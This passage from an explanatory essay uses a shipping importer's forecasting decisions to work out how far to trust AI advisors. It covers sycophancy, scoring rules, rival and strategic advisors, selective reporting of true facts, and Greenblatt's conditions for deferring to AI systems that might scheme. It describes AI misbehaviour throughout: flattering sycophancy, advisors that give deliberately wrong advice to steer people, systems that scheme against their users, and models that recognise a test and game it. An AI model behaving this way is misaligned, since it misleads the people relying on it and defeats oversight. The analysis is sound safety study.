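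Treating that forecast as independent would then count the opinion twice. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a Bayesian user receives examples that fit whatever hypothesis they have just stated. The user takes them for a fair sample and becomes more confident, but gets no closer to the truth. If the importer said the port would probably stay open, and two such examples each halved their odds of a closure, their probability of a closure would fall from 20% to 6% without their learning anything about the port. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a longer conversation, in which the chatbot sometimes picks the response that best supports the user's stated view. Even a user who reasons perfectly can become nearly certain of something false if they assume the chatbot is impartial.

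Sycophancy can't explain why an advisor says 70% to someone who has just said 20%, though it could explain an answer of 20%. If sycophancy affected the 70% forecast at all, it probably made it too low.

### Can scoring keep the advisor honest?

The importer could pay the advisor's owner according to the Brier score. If the advisor believes the probability is p but announces x, its expected score worsens by (x − p)², so the payment has to be large enough for this penalty to outweigh the gain from misleading the importer.

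Suppose the company would earn its $2,000 commission if the advisor said 40%, and the advisor's honest forecast is 20%. The expected penalty for saying 40% is 0.04 times the maximum payment, so that payment must exceed $50,000 for the penalty to outweigh the commission. That is more than the cost of rerouting. If the honest forecast is 35%, the expected penalty is only 0.0025 times the maximum payment, which would have to exceed $800,000, though the smaller lie costs the importer an expected $5,000 instead of $20,000. Finding an advisor whose owner earns no commission would be much cheaper.

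Scoring is more useful when the advisor has no outside interest and the only problem is carelessness or flattery. Even then, it works only if the questions resolve and the forecasts don't noticeably affect the outcome.

### Rival advisors

A second advisor can raise the cap on trust. Suppose two advisors are never wrong when honest, but each has a 10% chance of saying "yes" whether or not the claim is true. If those chances are independent, both will say "yes" to a false claim only 1% of the time, so two answers of "yes" raise the importer's probability from 20% to 96%. If the same company owns both advisors, or the same training gave them the same aims, two answers of "yes" still raise it only to 71%. Shared motives, like shared errors, limit the value of a second opinion. A rival with the opposite interest is especially useful. If a company that sells space on the original route also expects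 a closure, the importer can be fairly sure that the forecast isn't a sales pitch.

However, an advisor that expects the importer to consult a rival may change its own advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor that wants to bring a person's final estimate to a target, which may or may not be the truth. The advisor can predict what the person's AI assistant will say but doesn't know whether the person will ask it.

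Suppose the importer expects a ten-day closure, and the advisor wants them to plan for ten days. The importer may also ask an AI assistant, which will forecast 16 days. They give equal weight to their own estimate and to each piece of advice. If the advisor is certain that the importer will ask the assistant, it recommends four days, because the average of 10, 4 and 16 is 10. If there is only a 50% chance that the importer will ask, the advisor's best recommendation is about 8.2 days. The importer then plans for 9.1 days without the assistant's forecast and 11.4 with it.

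In this model, consulting a predictable rival every time doesn't protect the importer, because the advisor can completely cancel the rival's influence. The advisor misses its target by the widest margin when it is unsure whether the importer will consult the rival. The importer would do well to keep their second source private or choose one that is hard to predict.

The main objection is that the person in the model takes every recommendation at face value. An importer who suspected that "four days" was a counterweight would stop averaging it with the rest. The strategy would also ruin the advisor's record, since its recommendations would be deliberately wrong even when its aim was to make the person's final forecast accurate. But people may combine advice roughly as the model assumes. Liu and Sinchaisri ran a forecasting game with 69 participants, who gave some weight to each of two AI recommendations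 and about a third to their own first guess. When one advisor offset the other's known error, the participants' final forecasts were more accurate on average, so the tactic can help people as well as mislead them.

### Facts the importer can check

The importer needs much less trust if the advisor supplies facts they can verify. If it reports that the union has called a strike ballot, the importer can confirm this by phone, and in the earlier example the ballot alone raised their credence from 20% to 50%. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but can't lie. The importer can then also learn from what the advisor withholds. If the advisor has the minutes of the mediation meeting and would gain from alarming the importer, its failure to produce them suggests that the meeting went well.

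True facts can mislead when the advisor chooses which ones to report. Suppose there are ten possible warning signs, each present in 40% of the disputes that end in a closure and 10% of the others, independently of the rest. A sign that the importer picked in advance has a likelihood ratio of 4 if it is present. But an advisor that looks for all ten and reports the first one it finds will have something to report before 99% of closures and in 65% of other disputes. Its report therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and should raise the importer's probability of a closure from 20% to 28%, not to 50%. To avoid this problem, the importer should decide which questions to ask before the advisor starts looking.

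Yang and colleagues similarly recommend defending against sycophancy by splitting hard problems into steps that are quick to check, and by asking questions without suggesting an answer. Most of the concessions in their experiment came straight after the user first pressed an answer, though they didn't test whether splitting up a problem prevents them. The method is also limited because the importer can check the date of the ballot and the size of the strike fund, but not whether 70% is the right conclusion to draw from them.

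### Deferring to a system that might be misaligned

For some decisions, people may not be able to check even the steps. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) considers handing AI systems nearly all the work of managing the risks of advanced AI, including building the next generation of systems and making strategic choices. He sets two main conditions. The systems must not be *scheming*, or secretly working against the people who rely on them. They must also be aligned and competent enough to do good work on open-ended problems where feedback is poor and nobody can check the result.

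He suggests deferring first to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because he expects more capable ones to be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. The table of yes-or-no answers shows the possible benefit. An advisor that is 99% accurate, with a 1% chance of bad faith, can raise the importer's probability to 93%, while one that is 99.9% accurate, with a 10% chance of bad faith, can raise it only to 71%.

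Greenblatt also hopes that sufficiently trustworthy systems would work to make their successors more trustworthy, so the first ones needn't be perfect. He admits it is unclear how easy this would be, or whether it would work at all. A sceptic can object that the argument depends on having trustworthy systems to begin with, and that a system with hidden aims could pass them on to its successors.

A more serious difficulty is that the essay mostly assumes away scheming and anything else that would make behavioural tests misleading. This amounts to setting d close to zero, even though d is the limit on how far anyone can trust a very able advisor. Good behaviour in tests may not establish that an advisor is trustworthy, for the same reason that accurate forecasts about parcels don't. Højmark and colleagues give selected examples of models that recognised a test and chose the answer they expected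 it to reward. Greenblatt acknowledges that scheming is a large part of the problem, and considers deferring in a hurry very risky and much worse than buying more time.

His conditions concern much bigger decisions than where to send a cargo, but he also allows for partial deference, in which people rely on AI systems for some tasks and keep control of others. An importer could follow the advisor on the spring cargo, where a needless rerouting costs $40,000, and still refuse to let it choose a new port for the whole business.
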